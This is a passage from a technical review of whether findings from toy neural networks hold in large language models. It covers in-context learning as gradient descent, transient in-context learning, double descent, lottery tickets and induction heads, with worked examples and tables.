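The toy work therefore predicted how language models would encode numbers, but not how they would compute modular tasks. Nanda and colleagues' network had only one task, and waves whose periods did not fit its modulus would have been useless to it. The text a language model is trained on contains numbers mostly in decimal notation and in many kinds of question. One decimal adder with a conversion step at the end can handle all of them. The model makes many of its mistakes on months in that conversion step.

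The studies disagree about which layers compute the sum. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remainders mainly to attention layers and the approximate size to MLP layers. The other two groups found that MLP layers in GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B compute the sum, including its short waves. The studies used different models, but Zhou and colleagues' method may also explain part of the disagreement. They measured what each of the last 15 layers adds to the output scores. Kantamneni and Tegmark found attention heads near the end of GPT-J that take a finished sum from earlier MLP layers and pass it to the output. Zhou and colleagues' measure would attribute the remainder to such heads, even though another layer had computed it.

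The progress measures have no counterpart in large models yet. All three groups studied how trained language models add, not how the mechanism developed during pretraining. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix could be a starting point, since one of their models was Pythia-6.9B, which has public checkpoints. Measuring how well that model adds using only its helix at each checkpoint would show whether the number features form before accuracy on sums begins to rise.

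## In-context learning as gradient descent, and its disappearance with long training

In-context learning is a model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A prompt might show three film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and end with a fourth for the model to label. Researchers first saw a language model do this in GPT-3, which nobody had deliberately trained for it, but two claims about the ability came first from toy models. One is that the model learns from the examples by running gradient descent on them during a single pass through its layers. The other is that the ability can fade if training goes on long enough.

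### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Ordinary gradient descent changes a network's weights during training. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that a trained transformer also contains a second, much smaller model, which it fits to the prompt's examples as it reads them. In the simplest case the small model is a linear rule y = Wx. Its loss on N examples, and the change in W that one step of gradient descent makes with step size η, are

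L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (W xᵢ − yᵢ)²

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow the rule y = 2x. If gradient descent starts from W = 0 with a step size of 0.2, the errors are −2 and −4. Multiplied by their inputs, they become −2 and −8, which average −5, so ΔW = 0.2 × 5 = 1. For the query 3, the updated rule y = x predicts 3, which is halfway from the starting prediction of 0 to the right answer, 6.

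A single attention head can do the same sum. Besides its key, each position supplies a value, which is the information the head passes on from that position. Von Oswald and colleagues use linear attention, which omits the step that turns the head's scores into weights summing to one. Each example is one token holding both x and y, and the query token holds x and, in place of y, −W₀x, where W₀ is the starting weight. With W₀ = 0, the query token here is (3, 0). They then set the head's matrices by hand:

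- The key and the query both copy x and ignore y.
- The value is W₀x − y, the error of the starting rule.
- The output is multiplied by η/N, here 0.1.

| Example | Key × query | Value | Added to the query token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 × 3 = 3 | −2 | −0.6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 × 3 = 6 | −4 | −2.4 |

The total is −3, and the last step of the network multiplies by −1 to give 3, the same prediction as gradient descent.

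The layer also updates the examples, changing their targets from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, which are the errors left by the rule y = 1x. In this picture, each additional layer with the same weights therefore takes another step. The second layer predicts 4.5 and the third predicts 5.25.

### What small transformers learned from regression tasks

The construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks. Each task used a new linear rule that mapped ten input numbers to one output, and gave the network ten examples and a query. No task appeared twice, so the network could not memorize the answers.

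The trained layer closely matched the construction. Doubling one of its matrices and halving another leaves the output unchanged, so the researchers corrected for such differences in scale before comparing the weights. The trained weights then looked the same as the constructed ones, and a network halfway between the two had the same loss. On inputs larger than any in training, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse by the same amount. This is better evidence than shared success, because many algorithms would do well on the easy tasks.

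Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant they call GD++, which first transforms every input:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ) x

Here X is the matrix of all the inputs in the prompt, I is the identity matrix and γ is a tunable number. The matrix XXᵀ measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Plain gradient descent is slow when the curvature is uneven, because a step small enough for the most curved direction makes little progress in the flatter ones. With γ = 0.1, the transformation changes curvatures of 1 and 4 to 0.81 and 1.44, which reduces the ratio between them from 4 to about 1.8.

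The deeper networks could equally be running a second-order algorithm, since GD++ corrects for curvature. A first-order method uses only the slope of the loss, while a second-order method, such as Newton's, also uses its curvature and usually needs far fewer steps. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues showed theoretically that the best possible one-layer network takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which the step size varies with direction. Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on similar tasks and found gradient descent only in small models. Their larger models behaved like least squares, which computes the best-fitting rule directly.

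The weights are not conclusive either. For a network with five separate layers, the researchers had to tune ten numbers, a step size and a γ for each layer, to make GD++ match its predictions, and they could no longer blend the trained and constructed weights without raising the loss. The evidence for deep networks is therefore that the predictions agree. But several algorithms reach the same answer given enough steps, so the most informative comparison is how quickly the error shrinks from layer to layer.

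Von Oswald and colleagues also tested models closer to an ordinary transformer. With standard attention, the match to gradient descent was still good but worse than with linear attention, and it required small changes to the architecture. Placing an MLP before the attention layer let the network fit sine waves, because the small model could then be linear in the MLP's output. The researchers then gave a two-layer network x and y as separate tokens, as a language model would receive them. The first layer learned to copy each y next to its x, much like induction heads in language models, but only when that layer used standard attention. The network matched one step of gradient descent instead of two, after about ten times as much training.

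### The test on language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the regression networks were trained directly for in-context learning, on nothing but lists of input–output pairs from the same family of tasks used to test them. A language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, little of which has that form, and in-context learning emerges along the way. The regression results therefore show that a transformer can learn to run gradient descent when training rewards it, but provide little evidence about what pretraining produces.

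#### Order sensitivity

Shen and colleagues mainly argue that two equivalent algorithms must respond in the same way to a change in the order of the examples. Gradient descent averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference: (2, 4) followed by (1, 2) also gives ΔW = 1. Language models, however, are sensitive to order. The researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMa-7B the same eight news articles in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied more than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples, even when the fine-tuning method processed the examples in sequence.

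This rules out exact equivalence with ordinary gradient descent, but not an approximate version. The construction assumes that every example can attend to every other, while in a language model each position can draw only on earlier ones. With that restriction, two constructed layers are also sensitive to order. Given the examples (1, 2) and (2, 2), a step size of 0.2 and the query 3, they predict 2.82 in one order and 2.94 in the other. This difference is small, though, and Shen and colleagues' results suggest that it would have to be much larger in a real model.

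#### Sparse weights

Shen and colleagues also compared the constructed weights with those of LLaMa-7B. With 4,096 numbers each for x and y, as they allow for LLaMa, the construction's key and query matrices would each have about 67 million entries, of which only 4,096 are not zero. More than 99.99% of the weights in those matrices would have to be zero, along with about 75% of those in the value matrix. In LLaMa-7B, the share of weights close to zero was far lower.

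This evidence is weaker than it looks, because sparsity depends on the coordinates in which a model stores its vectors. Rotating all the vectors that an attention layer reads and writes, and adjusting its matrices to match, would fill in nearly all the zeros without changing what the layer computes. Von Oswald and colleagues say that the construction is not unique, and that only certain products of the matrices have to match. A fairer test would compare what the matrices do.

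Shen and colleagues also object that there is no account of how training would arrive at the weights in the construction, but von Oswald and colleagues' single layer did arrive at them on the regression tasks. Another of Shen and colleagues' objections is that the factor η/N depends on the number of examples, while a trained model's weights stay fixed as prompts vary in length. This may be a problem only for linear attention, since standard attention weights sum to one and so average over the examples.

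They also examined several checkpoints of GPT-J. Its weights kept changing while its ability to sort news articles by topic from examples stayed about the same, so they conclude that many different weight settings must support in-context learning. An explanation that relies on one exact setting would then be too narrow.

#### Comparing outputs

The most direct test compared in-context learning with gradient descent in the same model. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B between one and eight examples from four language tasks, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data for 200 passes. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of a single layer, which is where the construction would put the small model's weights. They compared the accuracy and the ten most probable next tokens.

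In-context learning was generally more accurate than fine-tuning. With eight examples, the fine-tuned model scored 36% to 49% on the four tasks, and it needed 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%. The two methods also made different tokens probable. Their ten most probable tokens overlapped less than those from two prompts with the same examples in a different order.

The accuracy gap is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that prompting a language model amounts to fine-tuning it. The overlap results are weaker evidence against that claim, because models fine-tuned with different settings usually overlapped little with one another too. The comparison also used fine-tuning for 200 passes on a handful of examples, which invites overfitting, while the construction takes one small step per layer on a small model whose location in a language model is unknown. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that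 they could not search every possible subset of weights for this small model, and that the universal equivalence they tested may be too strong a hypothesis.

#### Replies and later work

Von Oswald and colleagues already made much of the defence in their paper. They expected their findings on linear attention to explain only "a limited part of a complex process" and called for work on larger models. This claim is much weaker than the one Shen and colleagues refuted, but it leaves open whether the mechanism has any counterpart in a language model.

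There is little sign of a direct published reply to the test, and later work has mostly continued to use small models. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) argues that transformers with standard attention may classify examples by a form of gradient descent suited to non-linear rules. *Learning without training* (2025) still calls implicit gradient descent a prominent hypothesis, but notes that studies of standard transformers have mostly used prompts made of input–output pairs. Shen and colleagues mention that adding "Think step by step" to a prompt also improves answers, although the phrase contains no examples for gradient descent to fit.

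*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) takes the reverse approach and tries to train models so that gradient steps on a text have the same effect as putting the text in the prompt. This training would be unnecessary if gradient steps and prompting were already equivalent.

### A skill that appears and then fades

In the regression experiments, every task was new, so a network had to learn from the prompt. Training in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, for instance, used about 410 million different sets of classes, far too many to memorize. The task in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) could be solved in two ways. It used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 images of each. Each training sequence contained eight images with their labels, followed by a query image for the network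 to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the query, so the network could find a matching image and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels in its weights, which is called in-weights learning.

The two strategies were measured with separate test sequences. The test for in-context learning relabelled the characters 0 or 1 at random in each sequence, which made the stored labels useless and put chance at 50%. The test for in-weights learning left the query's character out of the examples.

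An earlier study by Chan and colleagues stopped training a network like this one after 500,000 steps, when its in-context accuracy was still rising. Singh and colleagues trained theirs for up to 50 million steps. In-context accuracy peaked and then slowly declined, while in-weights accuracy slowly increased. The training loss fell throughout, and the network labelled its training sequences perfectly, so neither measure showed that in-context learning was declining.

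They then varied the set-up to see what controls the decline.

| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect |
| Wider internal vectors | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More characters | Higher peak, slower decline |
| Some characters much more common than others, as words are in text | Later peak, slow decline |
| An extreme version of the same imbalance | Never appears |
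| Token vectors from LLaMa models in place of images | Lower peak, faster decline |
| Moderate weight decay | No decline in the time tested |
| Too much weight decay | Decline returns |

Singh and colleagues call the disappearance of in-context learning in a sense the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from a general solution to a more specific one. The effect of weight decay fits the account of grokking as a competition in efficiency, if in-context learning is the solution that needs smaller weights. With moderate weight decay, in-weights accuracy, rather than in-context accuracy, rose and then faded.

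It is less clear why a network without weight decay would abandon a strategy that already gives perfect accuracy. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention cannot match the query to an example perfectly, because it always gives some weight to the other positions. Labels stored in the weights could then make the network slightly more confident, which would still lower the loss. Singh and colleagues had not yet tested this explanation.

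### What replaced it, and a case in which it persisted

In the follow-up study *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tested how much the matching step matters. They reproduced the decline in a smaller transformer with two layers and no MLPs, trained on 12,800 characters. Each sequence had only two labelled images and a query.

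They found that the network did not switch to pure in-weights learning but ended up using the prompt to narrow down the possible labels and its weights to choose among them. Suppose that in training character X always has label 24 and character Y always has label 25. They swapped the two labels in the prompt and asked about X. Early in training, the network copied the swapped label, 25. Late in training it answered 24, as if it were ignoring the prompt. But it did barely better than guessing when neither label in the prompt was right, and it scored 98.7% when the right label was there, even next to the wrong image.

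The two strategies also shared parts of the network. Replacing the second-layer weights at every checkpoint with their final values reproduced nearly the whole history, including the rise and decline of in-context learning, so the switch must have taken place mainly in the first layer. The shared second layer helps explain why in-context learning appears even though the network later abandons it. A new network was slow to learn sequences that only in-context learning could solve, but one given the second layer of a network using the final strategy learned them quickly.

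Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues built a small mathematical model of the competition, in which the strategy that develops faster wins permanently if it can also reach an equally low loss. In-context learning developed faster, so they looked for training data that would remove its disadvantage in loss. In the original data, the query and its match in the prompt were different images of the same character, which made the matching imprecise. When they used the same image in both places, in-context learning appeared and did not fade.

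The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer like the one in the 2023 study. In-context learning declines much more slowly in this larger network, and even without the change it had not disappeared completely by the end of training. With the change, it showed no sign of declining, which is good evidence, but not proof, that it never would.

Other toy studies show that in-context learning does not always fade with training. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025), a network trained on Omniglot moved from in-context to in-weights learning, but a network fitting sine waves did the reverse under some conditions, adopting in-context learning only late in training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports fading in a one-layer network that never develops induction heads, so an explanation based on those heads cannot cover every case.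 The paper attributes the switch to a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity. There is also no agreed explanation of why in-context learning emerges and then fades. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) discusses a proposal that in-weights learning simply becomes more accurate once the network has seen enough examples of each class. It raises the question of why a general solution should later fade if it can emerge despite being less accurate.

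### Evidence from language-model checkpoints

Singh and colleagues called the lack of experiments on large language models perhaps the most significant limitation of their 2023 study. Little has been published since to fill the gap, and the clearest evidence comes from *Dual Process Learning* (2024), by Anand, Lepori and colleagues. They studied a narrower ability they call structural in-context learning, which means doing a task when one of the words is a token the model has never trained on. A person, for example, can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug" without having met either word.

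Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, was tested on arguments of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are …", where the answer is Z. The test covered checkpoints about every 5,000 steps up to step 141,000. When X, Y and Z were ordinary letters, accuracy improved until it was nearly perfect. When X was replaced with an untrained token, accuracy rose sharply early in training and then fell below chance.

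The researchers found a similar pattern in MultiBERTs, a set of models trained to fill in missing words. They trained probes to tell whether a word was a noun or an adjective, then applied them to sentences such as "The dog is happy" with random vectors in place of the noun and adjective. Accuracy peaked early in training and then dropped to chance. For real words, probes on the middle layers, which can use the rest of the sentence, were at first much more accurate than probes on the word's own starting vector. That advantage almost disappeared with training, and it shrank faster for common words than for rare ones.

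Neither result shows a language model losing in-context learning in general. Pythia's performance on the same task kept improving when the task used ordinary letters. In the MultiBERTs, the shrinking advantage may mean only that the starting vectors had come to contain the same information, which need not remove the ability to read the context. The failure on untrained tokens also has a simpler possible cause than competition between strategies. Anand and colleagues found in the toy version of their experiment that training moved the vectors of known words far from those of untrained ones. If this also happens in a language model, later layers would stop working on unfamiliar vectors because they had not been trained on such vectors.

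Their remedy supports this explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-2 large on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps while replacing about 10% of the tokens in each batch with random vectors. Accuracy on arguments with an untrained token rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy on ordinary arguments fell only from 93.3% to 92.3%. The success of such brief training suggests that the model could already follow the argument and only had to learn to tolerate unfamiliar vectors. In the toy models, by contrast, weight decay did not preserve structural in-context learning, although it had preserved in-context learning for Singh and colleagues.

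Shen and colleagues compared GPT-J checkpoints and found that the model's ability to sort news articles from examples hardly changed between them, which is evidence against a decline. The checkpoints cover only part of the model's training, and the comparison rests mainly on one task, but it directly measures ordinary in-context learning in a language model.

Pretraining on text makes a general decline in in-context learning unlikely. Many passages contain names, numbers or definitions that occur nowhere else in the corpus, so a model that stopped using the context would predict them badly. When a word recurs in a text, it is usually the identical token, which resembles the matched images in the experiment where in-context learning persisted. Text also has a very large vocabulary and many rare words, both of which slowed the decline in the toy networks. Singh and colleagues suggest that these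 two properties may explain why nobody had documented the effect in large language models, and warn that longer training could still reveal it.

A broader test could use the design of *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024), which measured how well eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, retrieved words from their context at 18 points in training. Running this test on both familiar and untrained tokens would show whether anything fades besides the ability to handle untrained tokens, and whether larger models lose that ability later.

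## Double descent and lottery tickets at larger scale

Researchers have looked for double descent and lottery tickets in larger networks far more often than for fading in-context learning in language models. Double descent and lottery tickets are both real, but they occur under narrower conditions than it first seemed.

### Why error peaks when a model can just fit its data

In double descent, held-out error falls, rises and falls again as the number of parameters grows on a fixed training set. Classical statistics predicts only the first fall and the rise, because a model with too few parameters misses the pattern and one with too many also fits the noise. Error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model can fit every training example exactly.

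For example, suppose a quantity equals 1 everywhere, but a noisy instrument reads 1.1 at x = 1.0 and 0.9 at x = 1.1.

- A model with one parameter, a constant, predicts the average of the readings, 1.0, which is right everywhere.
- A model with two parameters, a straight line, can fit both readings in exactly one way. The line drops by 0.2 over a distance of 0.1, so its slope is −2, and at x = 2 it predicts −0.9.
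- A third parameter could be a weight on an extra input that happens to be 1 for the first measurement and −1 for the second. Infinitely many settings now fit both readings. The one with the smallest weights, which gradient descent finds if it starts from zero, predicts about 1.5 at x = 2 when the extra input is 0.

The straight line does worst because only one line passes through both noisy measurements, and they are so close together that the noise makes its slope steep. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) explains the position of the peak by the smallest singular value of the table of inputs, which is close to zero when some training examples are hard to tell apart. An exact fit can multiply the noise by up to one divided by this value. The value is about 0.05 for the straight line, which allows a twentyfold increase, and about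 1.4 with the extra input.

For n examples with d independent, normally distributed inputs, there is an exact formula for the average held-out error that comes from noise. If σ² is the variance of the noise, then

error from noise = σ² × d / (n − d − 1) when d is below n − 1

error from noise = σ² × n / (d − n − 1) when d is above n + 1

| Parameters (d), with 100 examples | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
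|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from noise, in units of σ² | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The largest model has the least error from noise, although it fits the noise in its training data perfectly.

### Double descent in small networks

Belkin and colleagues named double descent in 2019, but descriptions of it go back about three decades further, according to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). Belkin and colleagues found it in two-layer neural networks, linear models built on random features, and random forests, which average many decision trees. Nakkiran and colleagues then studied deeper networks. When they gave some training examples wrong labels, the peak in test error grew and moved towards larger models. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports the same pattern, but it also found cases without a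 peak and concludes that the peak is not universal in deep learning.

*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) examined the threshold more closely by training networks of different sizes on noisy data for 4,000 epochs. Training accuracy rose with network size until it reached 100%. The networks around that size were the most sensitive to small input changes, as the straight line was in the example. Larger networks still fitted every training example but varied more smoothly between them.

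The peak also depends on how the researcher chooses among the possible fits. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) compared ordinary training, which produces a single network, with an approximate Bayesian method that averages the predictions of many networks. The averaged predictions had no pronounced peak in loss. With completely random labels in ten classes, their loss stayed close to 2.3, the loss from giving every class equal probability, while the loss from ordinary training peaked at roughly four times that.

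Regularization can also remove the peak, depending on which kind it is. *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* (d'Ascoli, 2020) distinguishes a peak that occurs when the number of examples equals the input dimension from one that occurs when the number of examples equals the number of parameters. Regularization suppresses the second but has little effect on the first.

### Why language-model scaling curves show no peak

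Scaling studies train language models of many sizes and plot their loss. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that regularization and early stopping may explain why double descent generally does not appear in the best-known of these studies, by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), or in similar work on image transformers. The example shows how both work. Fitting the straight line with an added penalty of 0.1 times the sum of its squared weights changes its prediction at x = 2 from −0.9 to 1.4. Early stopping helps because gradient descent fits the overall level of the line more than 1,700 times faster than the difference between the two readings, so it learns the steep slope very slowly.

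For language models, the size of the corpus would be enough to keep the peak from appearing without either measure. If the corpus is far too large for a model to memorize, the interpolation threshold lies at a far larger model size. The whole scaling curve would then lie to the left of the peak, where larger models do better for the ordinary reason that they capture more of the pattern.

This explanation assumes that the threshold moves with the amount of data, and there is some evidence of that in diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise from it. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a clear peak in these models. In experiments on small training sets, one of them with 2,048 examples, the peak moved to larger models as the data grew. The scaling curves alone cannot show how much regularization contributes. Researchers could find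 out by training language models of many sizes on a small, fixed corpus for many passes, with and without weight decay.

The term "double descent" also covers a different effect, seen in a real language model. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports that a 175-billion-parameter model's loss on certain tokens rose and later fell again during training. This is double descent over training time, not parameter count, and only the largest model showed it on these tokens. The researchers had selected the tokens because a 6.7-billion-parameter model got worse at predicting them. The result gives little evidence about whether larger models pass through a peak.

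A revised view of overfitting did carry over. Because of double descent, researchers could no longer assume that a model that fits noisy data perfectly must predict badly, or that parameter count measures a model's complexity. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* instead measures complexity by effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in weight space that the data determine. In both a linear model and ResNet-18, a common image network, effective dimensionality rises up to the threshold and then falls, while the parameter count keeps growing. Jeffares and van der Schaar also credit double descent with prompting researchers to reexamine the role of memorization in learning.

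### The lottery ticket procedure

A trained network can often lose 90% of its weights without losing accuracy. If engineers could train only the remaining 10% from the start, training might cost much less, but until 2018 most attempts to train such sparse networks from scratch gave worse results. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a way to make it work on small image networks:

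1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove a share of the weights with the smallest absolute values, typically 20%.
4. Reset every remaining weight to its value in the saved copy.
5. Train the smaller network, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until it is as small as required.

After seven rounds of removing 20% of the remaining weights, about 21% of the original weights are left, and after 15 rounds about 3.5%. Let θ₀ be the starting weights and m a mask of ones and zeros that marks which weights to keep. Multiplying each weight by its entry in the mask gives the subnetwork m ⊙ θ₀. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that every dense, randomly initialized network has a mask with few ones whose subnetwork trains to at least the original network's accuracy in at most the same number of steps. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

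They tested the idea on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Network | Weights | Task | Smallest share of weights that still matched the original | Change to the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | 266,000 | MNIST | 3.6% | None |
| Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6 | 4.3, 2.4 and 1.7 million | CIFAR-10 | About 2% | None |
| ResNet-20 (Resnet-18 in the paper) | 274,000 | CIFAR-10 | 11.8% | Lower, with a gradual warmup |
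| VGG-19 | 20 million | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | Gradual warmup |

The subnetworks often learned faster than the full network. A Lenet subnetwork with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier. To test whether the starting weights mattered, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new random ones. The subnetwork then took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest validation loss and was half a percentage point less accurate, so the mask alone could not explain the result.

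Frankle and Carbin conjectured that ordinary training works by finding and training a small subnetwork with lucky initial weights, but they did not test the idea. Their pruning procedure shows that such a subnetwork, with about 10% of the weights, can reach good accuracy when trained alone. If someone deleted it from the dense network, training might rely on a different 10%.

### What failed on larger image networks

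In the last two rows of the table, the procedure did not work without warmup at the learning rate normally used for these deeper networks. For ResNet-20, it did not work at that rate even with warmup. Liu, Sun and colleagues found a similar problem in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018). They removed 95% of the weights of VGG-16, an image network, and compared its original starting weights with new random ones. At a learning rate of 0.01, the original weights gave 92.6% accuracy and the random ones 91.8%. At 0.1, the figures were 93.2% and 93.1%. The original weights had almost no advantage at the higher rate, and random weights trained at that rate did better than a winning ticket trained at the lower one.

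Frankle and Carbin replied that starting values matter only at extreme sparsity. In their experiments, VGG-19 could lose up to 80% of its weights and still train well from new random values, but beyond that it needed the original ones. This explains part of the disagreement, but not the VGG-16 result at 95%.

In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) tried the lottery ticket procedure on much larger tasks. They used ResNet-50, an image network trained on the more than one million photographs in ImageNet, and a transformer trained to translate English into German. They tested sparsities from 50% to 98%, with several masks and several repeated runs for each. Neither network was as accurate as one pruned gradually during training, and the gap widened as more weights were removed. Giving networks with new random weights twice as many training steps narrowed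 the gap but did not close it. They thought the scale of the models and the difficulty of the tasks were the likely reasons for the gap.

### Rewinding to an early training step

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) fixed this in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* by resetting the weights to their values from early in training, a method they call rewinding. They trained the full network for k steps, saved its weights W_k, and started the subnetwork from m ⊙ W_k instead of m ⊙ θ₀. For ResNet-50, resetting to step 0 gave 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network. This was barely better than removing weights at random, which gave 73.1%. Rewinding to epoch 5, about 5% of the way through training, closed the gap with the full network.

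They explained the difference through the randomness of training, which shows the examples in a random order. They made two copies of a network, trained each with a different order, and measured the error of the networks on the straight line between them:

W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for α from 0 to 1

If the error stays flat along this line, the copies have reached the same broad solution and the network is stable. If it rises steeply, small differences in data order led them to different solutions. At step 0, only LeNet was stable. For every other full network, the error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing.

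Subnetworks at extreme sparsity matched the full network only when they were stable. ResNet-50's subnetworks became stable at epoch 5, and their accuracy recovered at about the same point. The lower learning rate and warmup that had made the original procedure work on deeper networks also made their subnetworks stable. The link is a correlation, since the researchers did not vary stability on its own, but it holds across several networks and explains both the successes and the failures.

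A weaker version of the hypothesis held with rewinding. An earlier version of the work, *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), claims only that a suitable subnetwork exists at some step k early in training, and reports one for ResNet-50 that needed only 20% of the weights from epoch 6 of 90. Because the weights at that point are no longer random, the researchers stopped calling these subnetworks "winning tickets". The larger networks had to be trained as a whole for a short period before such subnetworks could be found, whereas in the toy networks they were present at initialization.

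### Finding tickets without training the full network

None of this reduces the computation needed for training, because someone has to train the full network, often many times, to learn which weights to keep. Several groups therefore tried to choose the weights before training. One early method, SNIP, had ImageNet results only for a reduced version with 200 classes. Jeffares and van der Schaar judge that progress towards a workable method has been limited despite considerable effort.

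According to *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), an earlier study searched a randomly initialized Wide ResNet-50 for a good mask, without changing any weights, and found a subnetwork that classified ImageNet as accurately as a trained ResNet-34. This supports the idea that large random networks contain useful subnetworks, but searching for the mask is itself a form of training.

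Other work examines what a winning ticket preserves. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) discusses evidence that resetting the weights erases the signs (positive or negative) they learned, which a sparse network struggles to relearn. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) return to toy models in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*. On tasks built from logical clauses, the weights that survive pruning start close to the patterns the trained network ends up using. Measures of this closeness were often better at finding tickets than established methods based on weight size, but Bebchuk and Shavit have not shown that these measures work on a larger network.

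### Tests on language models

Few if any published studies appear to have tested the original procedure in pretraining a large language model. Such a test would take a lot of compute, since Frankle and Carbin's method can require 15 or more full training runs. In the closest test, Gale and colleagues found that the procedure failed on a translation transformer, although they did not try rewinding.

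The closest recent work is *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning in pretrained models, using problems whose answers a program can check. It reports that a random subset of the parameters is enough for this stage if the subset is large enough, so a pretrained model contains many usable subnetworks and no special procedure is needed to find one. This agrees with the rewinding results, because starting from a pretrained model is like rewinding to a very late step, when the network has already learned most of what it needs. It does not support the original claim about random starting weights, because pretraining has already changed those weights.

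### Frankle's later view

Jeffares and van der Schaar report that in 2023 Frankle said he no longer thought people should work on lottery tickets as a research area, though he still saw lessons in the paper for how to do research. In *Jonathan Frankle*, an interview on the Gradient Dissent podcast, he described the work as a success as science but "a bit of a swing and a miss" as a way of cutting the cost of training. The surviving weights are scattered irregularly through the network, and ordinary chips cannot easily skip the missing ones.

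Pruning practice did benefit. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues cite work by Renda and colleagues in which rewinding matched or beat the standard method of pruning a trained network and then fine-tuning it at a low learning rate. They also cite evidence that a subnetwork found on one image task can be reused for others, so the search need not be repeated for each task. In Gale and colleagues' comparison, simply removing the smallest weights during training, with some adjustments and 50% more training steps, left ResNet-50 with 20% of its weights and 76.5% accuracy, against 76.7% for the full network.

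Jeffares and van der Schaar see a wider influence on methods that store weights at lower precision or fine-tune only a few of them. That influence is harder to establish, since engineers had reasons to develop such methods anyway.

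## Findings that held in both small and large models

Double descent and lottery tickets depend on conditions that most large models do not meet. Some other findings have held up better across model sizes. Researchers first studied induction heads and a design called Canon layers in small models, then confirmed them in models with billions of parameters. Training instabilities and an effect called subliminal learning first appeared unexpectedly in large models, and researchers then reproduced them in networks small enough to analyse.

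### How an induction head works

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story mentions "Ada Okafor" and later "Ada" again, the head makes "Okafor" more probable as the next token. It does this for any tokens A and B, making B more probable after A B … A.

A single layer of ordinary attention heads cannot do this. A head would have to give a high score to the position of "Okafor" because the token before it was "Ada". But the score depends only on the query at the current position and the key at "Okafor", and without an earlier layer that key contains no information about "Ada". Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models copy more crudely, raising the probability of an earlier token if it could plausibly come next according to statistics learned in training.

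With two layers, a pair of heads can do the job:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The vector at "Okafor" now also records that "Ada" came before.
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head in the second layer computes a query that stands for "Ada".
3. The induction head computes its keys from the information copied in step 1, so the key at "Okafor" matches this query.
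4. The head passes on the identity of the token at the matching position, which raises the score of "Okafor" as the next token.

If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and has almost no effect.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. Patterns from ordinary text don't help predict random tokens, yet the heads still attended to the right positions. The researchers also examined the weights. If the account is right, both the matrix that compares queries with keys and the matrix that turns the attended token into output scores should favour identical tokens. Matrices that map tokens to themselves have mostly positive eigenvalues, and the induction heads were at the positive extreme for both matrices.

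### Induction heads in larger models

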